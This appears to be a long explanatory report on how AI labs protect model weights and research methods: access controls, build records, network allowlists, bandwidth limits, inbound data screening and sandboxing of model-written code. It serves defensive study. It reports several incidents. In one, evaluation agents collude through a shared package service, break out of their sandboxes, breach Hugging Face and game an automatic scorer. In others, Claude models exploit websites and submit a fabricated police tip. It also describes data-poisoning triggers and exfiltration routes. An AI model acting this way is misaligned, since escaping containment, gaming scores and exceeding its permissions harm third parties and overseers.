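OpenAI's 2024 design ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. By 2026, OpenAI's identity team was protecting weights across several clouds, according to its job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*. Each cloud has its own accounts and permissions, so when an employee changes teams, administrators have to remove her old access in all of them. In August 2026 OpenAI also reported reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold all the time, so the expiring grants of 2024 had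 evidently not eliminated them.

It is hard to judge how well the 2024 design worked. OpenAI had hired a security consultancy to attack its research environment, and its own staff ran further tests, but the outline gives no results. The main public evidence is the July incident, which revealed a good deal about shared services and credentials. It began with models already running inside, so it revealed little about whether a thief could have got through the login and approval steps.

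### Hardened workstations and secure rooms

All of these checks rely on the researcher's computer being secure. Malware on her laptop could wait until she had logged in, used her key and received the second person's approval for a genuine request, and then copy files through her open session.

The hardened workstations at level 3 of Google's 2024 scale, which Google called high-trust developer environments, are meant to prevent this. Google did not specify how to build one. Hardening usually means removing whatever the work does not need, so the machine runs only programs on an approved list, and the user cannot install software or change security settings and reads email on another computer. The network may also require proof of what software the machine is running before allowing it to connect.

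Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose going further, with secure rooms and locked-down laptops, in response to two leaks. Meta had planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but the model appeared on the forum 4chan a week after the announcement. Then, in January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. A lab could avoid such leaks by only letting outsiders send questions to a model, but auditors need deeper access to test it well.

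The secure rooms would resemble those in which governments handle secret documents. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings, the walls block sound and electronic signals, guards protect the room, and staff check it for hidden devices. Inside, auditors could work freely with the weights. The locked-down laptop is a milder measure. It has no working USB port, printer connection or video output, and its minimal operating system does little more than log the user in and connect her to the lab's research system. Volkov and his co-authors call this "human-bandwidth" access, meaning it is limited to what a person can read on a screen and type on a keyboard.

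This protects weights because they are so large. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A thief who photographed the screen and captured 5,000 bytes per picture would need 28 million pictures. Software that displayed the data as dense patterns could speed this up considerably, so the lab would still have to monitor what the terminal shows. The protection is weaker for a new training method, which might fit in a single picture.

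The proposal is an opinion piece, and Volkov and colleagues leave open whether a secure room would reduce an auditor's productivity by a fifth or by a factor of ten. Anthropic has started to study a similar question for its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety roadmap, the company planned a very small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few permitted remote connections and matching physical security. By October 2026 it had built prototypes and was running jobs in them to measure how much productivity fell, but had made the physical controls a lower priority. The update gives no figure for the loss. Anthropic had also listed the controls such an environment would need and begun to introduce them in its working systems.

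### Runs outside the lab's cluster

If a researcher trains a model on a machine rented elsewhere, the job bypasses the lab's admission control, no colleague receives a request, and no company log records the run. The lab can affect such runs only indirectly, by controlling access to what they need and what anyone can do with the results.

She cannot fine-tune the lab's model on a rented machine unless she can copy its weights out of the lab. The approvals and network rules that protect the weights from theft therefore also prevent many unauthorised runs, provided that no stray copies exist. Smaller files are harder to keep inside the lab. Her 20,000 code repairs might be less than 100 megabytes, and the training script only a few kilobytes.

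The lab can also control how staff buy computing power. It can require them to open cloud accounts only under a central company account, where administrators can see every machine and block unapproved processors. Its finance team can question invoices from other providers. These measures should catch a team that buys extra capacity to meet a deadline. However, a small fine-tuning run can be cheap enough for a researcher to pay for with her own bank card, and these measures will not catch that.

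With partners and contractors, the lab has to rely largely on its agreements. Under ASL-3, Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent security, including role-based access, code review by several people, audit logs and protection against insiders. In 2026 Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Individual workers may still ignore what their employer has signed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work.

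### Build records as a condition of release

A lab can also adopt a provenance rule, under which no model goes into a product unless a trustworthy record shows that an approved environment produced it. The idea comes from ordinary software, where a "build" turns source code into a finished program. Google (2023) argued that training is also a kind of build, because it transforms inputs into an output, and that developers can therefore apply the records and signatures used for software builds to it. Anthropic had made much the same argument three months earlier, when it said such records would give each model a chain of custody back to its developer.

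A common standard for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose levels reflect how hard it is to forge a record or tamper with a build. Under SLSA's *Build* requirements, a Level 1 platform automatically records who built something, by what process and from which main inputs, but the record is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform creates and signs the record itself, so later changes to the model or the record can be detected. Level 3 adds protection during the build by preventing runs from influencing one another, even within the same project, and preventing user-written steps from accessing the platform's secret signing key.

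Protecting the signing key is especially important for model training because the researcher's own code may run for days on the platform that certifies the result. On a Level 2 platform, her training script might find the key and use it to certify a model that she had trained at home. According to SLSA, forgery at this level may be easy. At Level 3, her script cannot reach the part of the platform that holds the key, so she cannot obtain a valid signature for a run that never took place on the platform. The separation between runs also prevents one job from inserting altered weights into another job's output.

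According to SLSA, most adversaries would be unable to exploit the kind of flaw needed to forge a Level 3 record. A lab should be cautious about relying on this when the adversary could be a model in training, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models found and combined several previously unknown flaws in the software around them.

The check takes place before release and might require a signature from the approved research cluster, code from a reviewed repository and a valid record for the parent checkpoint. Requiring the parent's record extends the check back through each round of fine-tuning to the original pretraining run. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept that generates such records on GitHub and Google's cloud, suggests that the system that serves models to users could validate each new model before serving it. If someone found a flaw in a training framework, the lab could also use the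 records to look up which models were trained with it and might need retraining.

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper, describes how the company uses provenance to protect its AI models. It builds partly on Binary Authorization for Borg, Google's internal system for checking that software is authorised before it runs on the company's clusters. In its 2024 framework, Google specified SLSA Build Level 3 for model provenance at the first level above ordinary company security. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it used SLSA in a build pipeline that verifies signatures, but did not state which level it had reached.

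Research fits this scheme less neatly than product engineering does. Google Cloud points out that AI training is often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. A researcher may stop a run, adjust a setting by hand, average the weights of two checkpoints and continue. Unless each step goes through the platform, the records will have a gap, and examining the finished model cannot fill it because the weights do not reveal how they were produced. Adopting Level 3 also usually requires significant changes to the build platform, according to SLSA.

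A record can be valid even if the model is unsafe or some of the work behind it took place outside approved environments. For example, an employee could use an unapproved model on a rented machine to write 20,000 training examples, then bring them into the cluster. The record would correctly list the dataset as an input, but it would not show where the examples came from unless the lab required provenance for datasets too. If the lab checks records only before external release, staff can also use an undocumented model inside the company to write code or generate more data. Preventing this would require the same check for internal use.

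### Ideas that employees remember

None of these controls can prevent a researcher from testing an idea outside the company from memory. Suppose she remembers an unpublished way of scoring answers in reinforcement learning. At home she downloads an open-weight model, rents a few processors with her own card, writes forty lines of code and tries the method on public data. She has taken no weights or files, so the storage and network controls have nothing to block. The payment does not appear in the company's accounts, and no contractor is involved whom the company could hold to an agreement. She doesn't need a build record to find out whether the idea works. A secure room would not have helped either, because she would still remember the method after leaving it.

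A lab can forbid such tests in its employment contracts, but it will rarely find out about them. It can also tell fewer people about its most valuable methods, but this slows collaboration and leads researchers to repeat one another's work. Quick approvals would probably do more to deter honest staff, because someone who can get an approved machine within an hour has little reason to pay for one herself.

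The harm from a single test may be small, because the lab keeps its model and a result on a small open-weight model may not carry over to a much larger one. But the unpublished method is now on a machine the lab does not control, where an intruder could copy it. If the test goes well, the researcher may propose the idea at work and run it again on the approved cluster. The approvals, logs and build record for the second run would be accurate but would not include the first run.

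## What may cross the network boundary

An approved job usually needs things from outside the cluster. The researcher's fine-tuning run may depend on a software library that isn't installed there, and she may want to send the results to a colleague at another site. These transfers cross the network boundary, the points where traffic can enter or leave the environment. The lab must decide what may cross in each direction and how fast.

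### Outbound connections

A lab can block all outbound traffic by default and permit only what the work needs. A firewall checks the destination of each new connection against an allowlist and blocks any that isn't listed. OpenAI ran its research clusters this way in 2024. A list of forbidden destinations would protect much less, because a thief can rent a new server that isn't on it.

Name lookups also need to be restricted. Before connecting to a website, a program looks up the site's numerical address through a directory service. An attacker who controls a domain can send data out inside these requests, a few dozen characters at a time, even if the firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. An internal directory service that looks up only listed names prevents this.

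An allowlist entry can permit more than its author intended. If a job saves its results to a commercial cloud storage service and the entry covers the whole service, the job can reach the lab's own storage and also any account a thief has opened with the same provider. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it uses cloud providers' policy tools to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It also rejects requests from unapproved network locations to operate on sensitive resources, which is meant to make a stolen access token useless on the thief's own machines.

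A lab can keep storage traffic off the public internet by using a private link, which runs over the cloud provider's internal network. OpenAI used private links extensively where providers offered them, partly to keep its allowlist short. Engineers are more likely to check what every entry is for when the list is short.

Software packages and web pages come from too many places for a lab to set up a private link to each, so it can keep its own copies. A machine outside the research environment downloads selected packages from public repositories, and the lab checks them and puts them on an internal server called a mirror. Jobs then install packages from the mirror without contacting the public repository. A model that is learning to answer research questions can search a saved collection of pages instead of the live web. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and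 colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research methods, lists related measures for labs that face organised criminals or dishonest insiders: fixing each package at a known version, auditing the outside code they depend on, and copying other people's code repositories in a separate environment.

A package mirror protects the boundary best if it serves only the packages it already holds. Many package servers fetch missing packages from the internet on request. This saves work, but it lets a job inside the environment trigger a request to the outside, and the job can hide information in the package name. A server connected to both sides can also become a way out of the environment if its software has a flaw, and in 2026 a shared package service failed as a barrier.

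### Why some outside access remains

Saved copies go out of date, and some research cannot use them. A model can't learn to operate a live online service from a snapshot of its pages, and an outside company might run its tests only on its own machines. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was sometimes vital to allow exceptions, with compensating controls, because researchers' needs change quickly. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that some but not all of its autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes, and that its safeguards for the most widely used agents included lists of permitted websites.

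A firewall controls only which services a job contacts directly, so every permitted service becomes part of the boundary. If a job may contact a code-hosting site that runs programs for its users, it can submit a program that makes the site contact a third machine. The firewall records only the connection to the permitted site. Before permitting a service, the lab therefore needs to know what the service can do on a caller's behalf and who else can read what the job sends there.

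The lab also depends on other organisations to configure their systems correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Testers were running the models without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment gave the models internet access. A perfect allowlist on Anthropic's own cluster would not have corrected that misconfiguration.

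### Incoming data and code

A list of approved sources works less well for incoming material, because an attacker can plant something harmful in a source that the lab has good reason to use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public procedure for incoming material. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI labs, government and data-centre companies, and is meant for labs that want to reach RAND's highest Security Level. The standard is a preliminary draft that Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise substantially.

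Suppose the researcher wants 20,000 more code repairs from a public website. Under the draft, the files first go to a staging area that is physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Software there screens them for poisoned training examples, jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) and other inputs that attackers designed to mislead a model. Files that pass can move inside. Any that the software flags, or cannot process or classify with confidence, stay in quarantine until a person reviews them.

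The screening applies to anything a model might read, including test questions, configuration files, images, audio and video. Thiergart and colleagues make it this broad because they expect models to do security engineering and sensitive research. A model that reads a malicious instruction in a configuration file could sabotage that work, even if nobody uses the file for training.

Human review limits how sensitive the software can be. If a lab brings in one million documents and the software wrongly flags one in a hundred, reviewers have 10,000 harmless documents to read. At two minutes each, this takes one person more than eight working weeks. The lab can make the software less sensitive, but then more malicious files get through. Thiergart and colleagues let each lab set this balance, with stricter thresholds for riskier material such as training data and infrastructure code. They also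 let the lab review only a sample of the quarantined files, if the sample is large enough to show how well the software works.

The larger weakness is that people review only what the software has stopped, so an attack that fools the software enters the lab without human review. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and concede that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require labs to invest in better methods but are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come.

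Poisoned data is hard to detect because no single example has to look malicious. An attacker might publish several hundred code repairs that all use the same unusual function name and leave out the same minor safety check. A reviewer who opened one would see a slightly careless repair, but a model trained on all of them might learn to leave out the check whenever the name appears. The attacker could then use the name as a trigger. If the lab screens data with a language model, the attacker can also write text to mislead that model. Thiergart and colleagues warn of such attacks on automated code review, and of attackers who tamper with software and training data together.

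A failure of inbound controls can later cause a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who poison training data so that the resulting model, when triggered, gathers or sends out the lab's research methods. Screening inbound data therefore does not justify relaxing outbound controls.

Staging is still worthwhile without reliable detection. It probably helps most against crude attacks, which are common enough to matter, since the experts in the RAND study judged that even amateurs could attack through outside software. Holding each new package version for a week gives other users time to discover an obvious attack. But the delay also applies to security fixes, so someone needs the authority to let an urgent one through early.

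### Limits on outbound bandwidth

If a thief's program gets inside and finds a permitted route out, the lab can still limit how quickly data leaves. Like the locked-down laptop, this relies on the size of the weights. The minimum time for a transfer is:

time = size in bits / permitted rate

A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Transferring it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

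| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Research note | 1 megabyte | 0.008 seconds | 8 seconds |

Compression weakens the protection. A thief willing to accept a somewhat less accurate model can store each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen, which cuts the slower transfer to about 46 days. The lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest usable version of the model rather than on the file it keeps.

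The limit also has to apply to total outgoing traffic. If fifty jobs may each send 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls all of them can copy out the full weights in less than four days.

A low limit makes it harder for the thief to blend in with normal traffic. A thief who used only a tenth of the permitted rate would need less than two days to copy the model under a limit of 1 gigabit per second, but about five years under a limit of 1 megabit per second, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

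### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the fullest account of this method by a lab. The company had put "preliminary" bandwidth controls around the environments that hold its weights and described them as more experimental than its other new measures. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, its security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the permitted rates until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed.

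To set a limit, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and it says this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It saw the controls as preparation in case it one day had to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed bandwidth limits first among ten notable controls on its weights, but claimed only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" models slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, reports that the limits were still on the list in August. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have a known weakness.

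Anthropic gives no figure for the permitted rate in its 2025 or February 2026 account. The rate determines how long its security team would have to notice and stop a theft, from a single night at 1 gigabit per second to weeks at 1 megabit per second. Anthropic has since moved further towards isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

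Thiergart and colleagues would rely less on detection and have hardware enforce the limit, so that it holds even if a thief takes over the software unnoticed. The hardware would sit at the edge of a weight enclave, a protected zone around the model, and the lab would set the rate low enough to make theft infeasible within an acceptable time. The NIST control they build on also requires labs to run their own tests of whether data can be taken out.

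### When a low limit is practical

A limit of 1 megabit per second allows about 10.8 gigabytes a day, or roughly 22 megabytes for each of 500 researchers. That is enough for text and summary results but not for large datasets. To reduce this traffic, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the lab could remove a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave, combine results inside the protected zone, or move data-heavy systems into that zone.

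The method assumes that the weights are much larger than everything the lab needs to send out. A research cluster may meet this condition, but a public-facing service may not. If ten million customers each receive 200 kilobytes a day, the service sends out 2 terabytes daily, the size of the example model. A limit that allowed this traffic would also allow all the weights to be sent out within a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such cases need other controls.

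Training across several sites is also difficult because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. The draft would have staff use encrypted drives for transfers above the limit, and it acknowledges that this may make multi-site training infeasible. Drives can also be used to get around the limit, since a single portable drive can hold 2 terabytes. The lab therefore has to control who can connect a drive, who can carry it out of the building and who holds the key.

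A thief may not need the weights. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic treats about 10,000 transcripts as the volume at which distillation becomes a serious concern, if they also produce a real improvement in the model trained on them. If each transcript is 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total 1 gigabyte and would take just over two hours to send out at the slower rate.

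### Why methods are harder to confine

The one-megabyte research note in the table takes eight seconds to send, and no practical rate limit would do much to stop it. Even at a thousandth of the slower rate, sending it would take a little over two hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that materially improve an AI system, lack a natural "size defense".

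Some insights are large, such as a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, but they can still be copied out quickly. At 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines come to 2 megabytes, which take 16 seconds to transfer at 1 megabit per second. Participants in the RAND study said that someone could give away even a major advance, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, in a casual conversation at a party.

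Training methods are harder to contain than weights, and size is only part of the reason. A lab can keep weights on a few servers, but people need to write a method into code and discuss it with the engineers who will use it. The same training recipe may exist in a code repository, a design document, a slide presentation and several people's memories, and a thief needs only one of them. Outsiders can also sometimes infer a method from the released model's behaviour, which the lab's network controls cannot prevent.

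Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 kinds of attack, including six that they added for insights, such as drawing information out of employees in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. They drew on earlier work and the judgement of 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in May 2025 while the others contributed remotely. The experts were most concerned about people, especially employees who reveal something by accident. This is informed opinion, not a measurement of how labs lose their methods, but it is consistent with the fact that an employee can reveal an idea in a conversation, which carries far too little information to reveal a model.

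A stolen training method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it. But a thief with those resources can apply the method to many models. The RAND study cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A well-funded rival could therefore gain more from a method than from any single model.

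Bandwidth limits cannot stop insights from leaking, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, which limit how much each person and system can learn. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the lab defines formal compartments, monitors information that moves between them, and restricts copying from the screen and clipboard. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and staff may not use AI coding assistants that run outside the lab.

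An assistant inside the lab that can read the whole codebase may also reveal one team's secret method when it answers another team's question. The allowlist and the bandwidth limit don't apply to that answer because it never crosses the network boundary.

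## Containing code that AI models write and run

Much of the traffic inside a research cluster now comes from programs that a model has just written. To teach a model to repair software, a lab has to let it edit files, run tests, read the errors and try again. Each attempt produces new code, which runs before anyone can read it.

People couldn't read all of this code afterwards either. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a task. At one transcript a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them. Anthropic instead used an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, then had Claude review those.

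A lab therefore has to treat a model's code as untrusted. Most of it is harmless, but a model may delete the wrong files or find an unintended way to raise its score. OpenAI also requires sandboxes for software that a model's output could compromise. For example, a file made by the model might trigger a flaw in a grading program.

### Containers, virtual machines and network layers

A container gives a program its own view of the files and running processes on a machine, but the program still uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Containers start quickly and use little memory, so a lab can run thousands at once. But if code in one container exploits a flaw in the kernel, it may take over the host and every other container on it. gVisor, which OpenAI used for some higher-risk tasks in 2024, reduces this danger by handling many of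 a program's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

A virtual machine (VM) imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel still controls only the VM. To reach the real machine, it usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that divides the real machine among the virtual ones. A hypervisor exposes less to attack than a full kernel does, although researchers have found serious flaws in hypervisors too. VMs need more memory than containers and start more slowly. Micro-VMs use less memory and start faster than ordinary VMs because they leave out most of the imitated devices.

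Many labs run containers inside a VM. How much this helps depends on how many jobs share each VM, because containers in the same VM share its kernel.

Containers and VMs protect the host and neighbouring jobs, but a job in a well-built VM can still attack outside websites if it has an open internet connection. Preventing this requires network controls. A lab can enforce them on the machine that runs the job, where they are easy to tailor, or at a gateway elsewhere in the cluster. Code that takes over the machine may be able to change that machine's rules, but the gateway would still block its traffic. Neither control helps much if the job is allowed to contact a service that can itself reach the internet.

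### The July 2026 incident

Before the incident, OpenAI ran each training or evaluation job in its own container and controlled network access separately. It wanted to give each agent a usable computer, with a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. Some jobs had no internet access or tools, while others could read web pages through a central cache. Jobs got packages from a shared internal service, which ran on JFrog's Artifactory software and could fetch packages from the internet.

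The incident centred on ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype of similar size that it never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other skills.

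The first warning signs appeared two months earlier, in training runs. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

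On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found evidence of the takeover. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weak points they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the message board's significance. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

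Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, through a different flaw in the package service. The next day, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. One tried to connect to the internet from its virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package service.

Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, gained administrator control of a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

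Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, where agents had taken control of another cluster. This takeover was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigation uncovered evidence that connected OpenAI's models to the attack. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' breach until a week after it happened.

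In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to obtain the test solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July at OpenAI's request and reached a different conclusion. According to Forlini, they found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task before the attack, and broke in mainly to learn how to get the automatic scorer to accept answers they had not earned. On both accounts, the agents were trying to get a better score. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them later took part in the attack.

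Impossible tasks probably made this worse. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Training also contributed. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned a positive score by going around missing or broken tools, and that such probing had increased during one of the prototype's training runs. The prototype had also trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the package service. Repairing the service in early July closed the known routes, but the prototype had already practiced finding ways around its limits.

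### An indirect path to the internet

The jobs had no direct internet access. OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated" and said package installation was its only permitted network use. To allow this, a shared service with internet access took requests from the jobs' untrusted code and fetched files for it. If an agent could make the service fetch something other than a package, the agent had internet access.

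Every job had permission to contact the package service from inside its container, so a stronger sandbox would not have blocked this path. The service also let agents in different runs exchange messages through the storage they shared, even though OpenAI had given each run its own container.

OpenAI had introduced the service partly to reduce contact with outside sites, and it probably did reduce contact by careless or broken code. But the boundary then depended on the security of one commercial program, and the models found several previously unknown flaws in it. The repairs before 7 July dealt with the flaws OpenAI knew about but left the service connected to both sides of the boundary.

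### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required every job in the affected environment to use a micro-VM. It initially blocked all outbound traffic from these jobs, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. In August it set out a longer-term design, which assumes that an attacker may take over any single job, service or machine, perhaps through an unknown flaw.

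| Change | Reported as in force by 26 August 2026 | Still under way |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Required for high-risk or untrusted code from models | Moving many paused jobs into environments that meet the new standard |
| Two network layers | Separate controls at the sandbox and in the wider cluster for high-risk or untrusted code | Narrowing outbound access across all research clusters |
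| Shared services | Artifactory removed from the affected environment | Isolating, restricting or replacing other services that risky jobs can reach |
| Testing the boundary | First assessments by existing security and attack-testing teams | Regular automated tests, and continuous simulated attacks by OpenAI's own models |

The division between the columns is approximate because OpenAI lists all of this work under "Changes made" but describes much of it as something it is doing or developing. The entry on paused jobs comes from OpenAI's update of 18 August.

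The two network layers address the July failure most directly. In the old environment, an agent that could misuse the package service could also use that service's internet connection. In the new one, a separate firewall should still block traffic from a compromised service. OpenAI is also adding controls that prevent jobs and services from changing their own network limits. These controls are warranted because, on 19 July, agents with control of a cluster created new public entry points into part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

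Two layers provide much less protection if they can fail together. For example, if the same administrator account controls both, an agent needs only that account to get past both. OpenAI calls the controls independent but has not published who administers each layer or what software they share, so outsiders cannot judge how independent they are.

One shared route remains by design, a cached internet service. High-risk jobs may use it where specific work needs it, and other research jobs may get approval to fetch live pages through it. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to write to Hugging Face and to set up a relay there. A service that returns only stored pages would prevent this, but one that passes on live requests needs strict limits on what those requests can do.

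The redesign did not close every gap immediately, and an agent still reached a public chatbot in September. When OpenAI began to resume frontier training in October, it used offline environments instead of filtered internet access. By then it had also done at least some of the boundary testing it promised in August.

### Internet access left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and nine days after the disclosure Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found the three cases of unauthorised access by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A search of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity.

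The same outside partner built the evaluations in all four cases. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the partner's misconfigured environment was online, so Claude did not have to break out of it. OpenAI reported a similar case from tests run by the security company Irregular. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, so the model attacked the real site.

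Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and had pre-release models attack the virtual machines so that engineers could fix the weaknesses the models found. In recent evaluations inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

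The best practices that Anthropic set for outside testers also apply to its own evaluations. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Before the runs begin, the model under test should examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape under close human supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. If it succeeds, it should stop and report the escape. This tests the sandbox against the same model it will have to contain, but a model that held back would make the sandbox look more secure than it is.

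Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible. They should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model that it has no access. A false statement of that kind may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real.

### Claude's actions on live websites

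A sealed sandbox doesn't help when testers want a model to have internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cyber test. According to Anthropic, the model then took a series of unauthorised actions.

On 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed more cases from evaluations and from Anthropic staff's use of Claude. Models had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in their web tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier cyber incidents.

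Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most of the cases began with an obstacle. In one, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw on the server and used it to finish the calculations. In another, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

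The best-known case had a different cause, a gap in the model's instructions. On 18 July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it went no further. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

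Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards, accesses websites* reports that the suspension will last until the company can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic has stopped some public evaluations and moved others offline. In tests, its new blocking tools stopped every reported case, but the developers already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the tools would stop behaviour they have not yet seen.

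The suspension of internet access applies to evaluations, but at least one of the disclosed cases came from a researcher's ordinary use of Claude. For ordinary use, Anthropic plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with strong isolation and more frequent monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

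### AISI's test of a hardened network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests of how well newer models can attack AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. Specialists tried to secure Zero Energy. It has stronger controls than the earlier range, and its designers did not plant a way in.

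The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research domains. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain. They started with a computer on the network but no login details for the company's systems, and had no human help.

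Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its other run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

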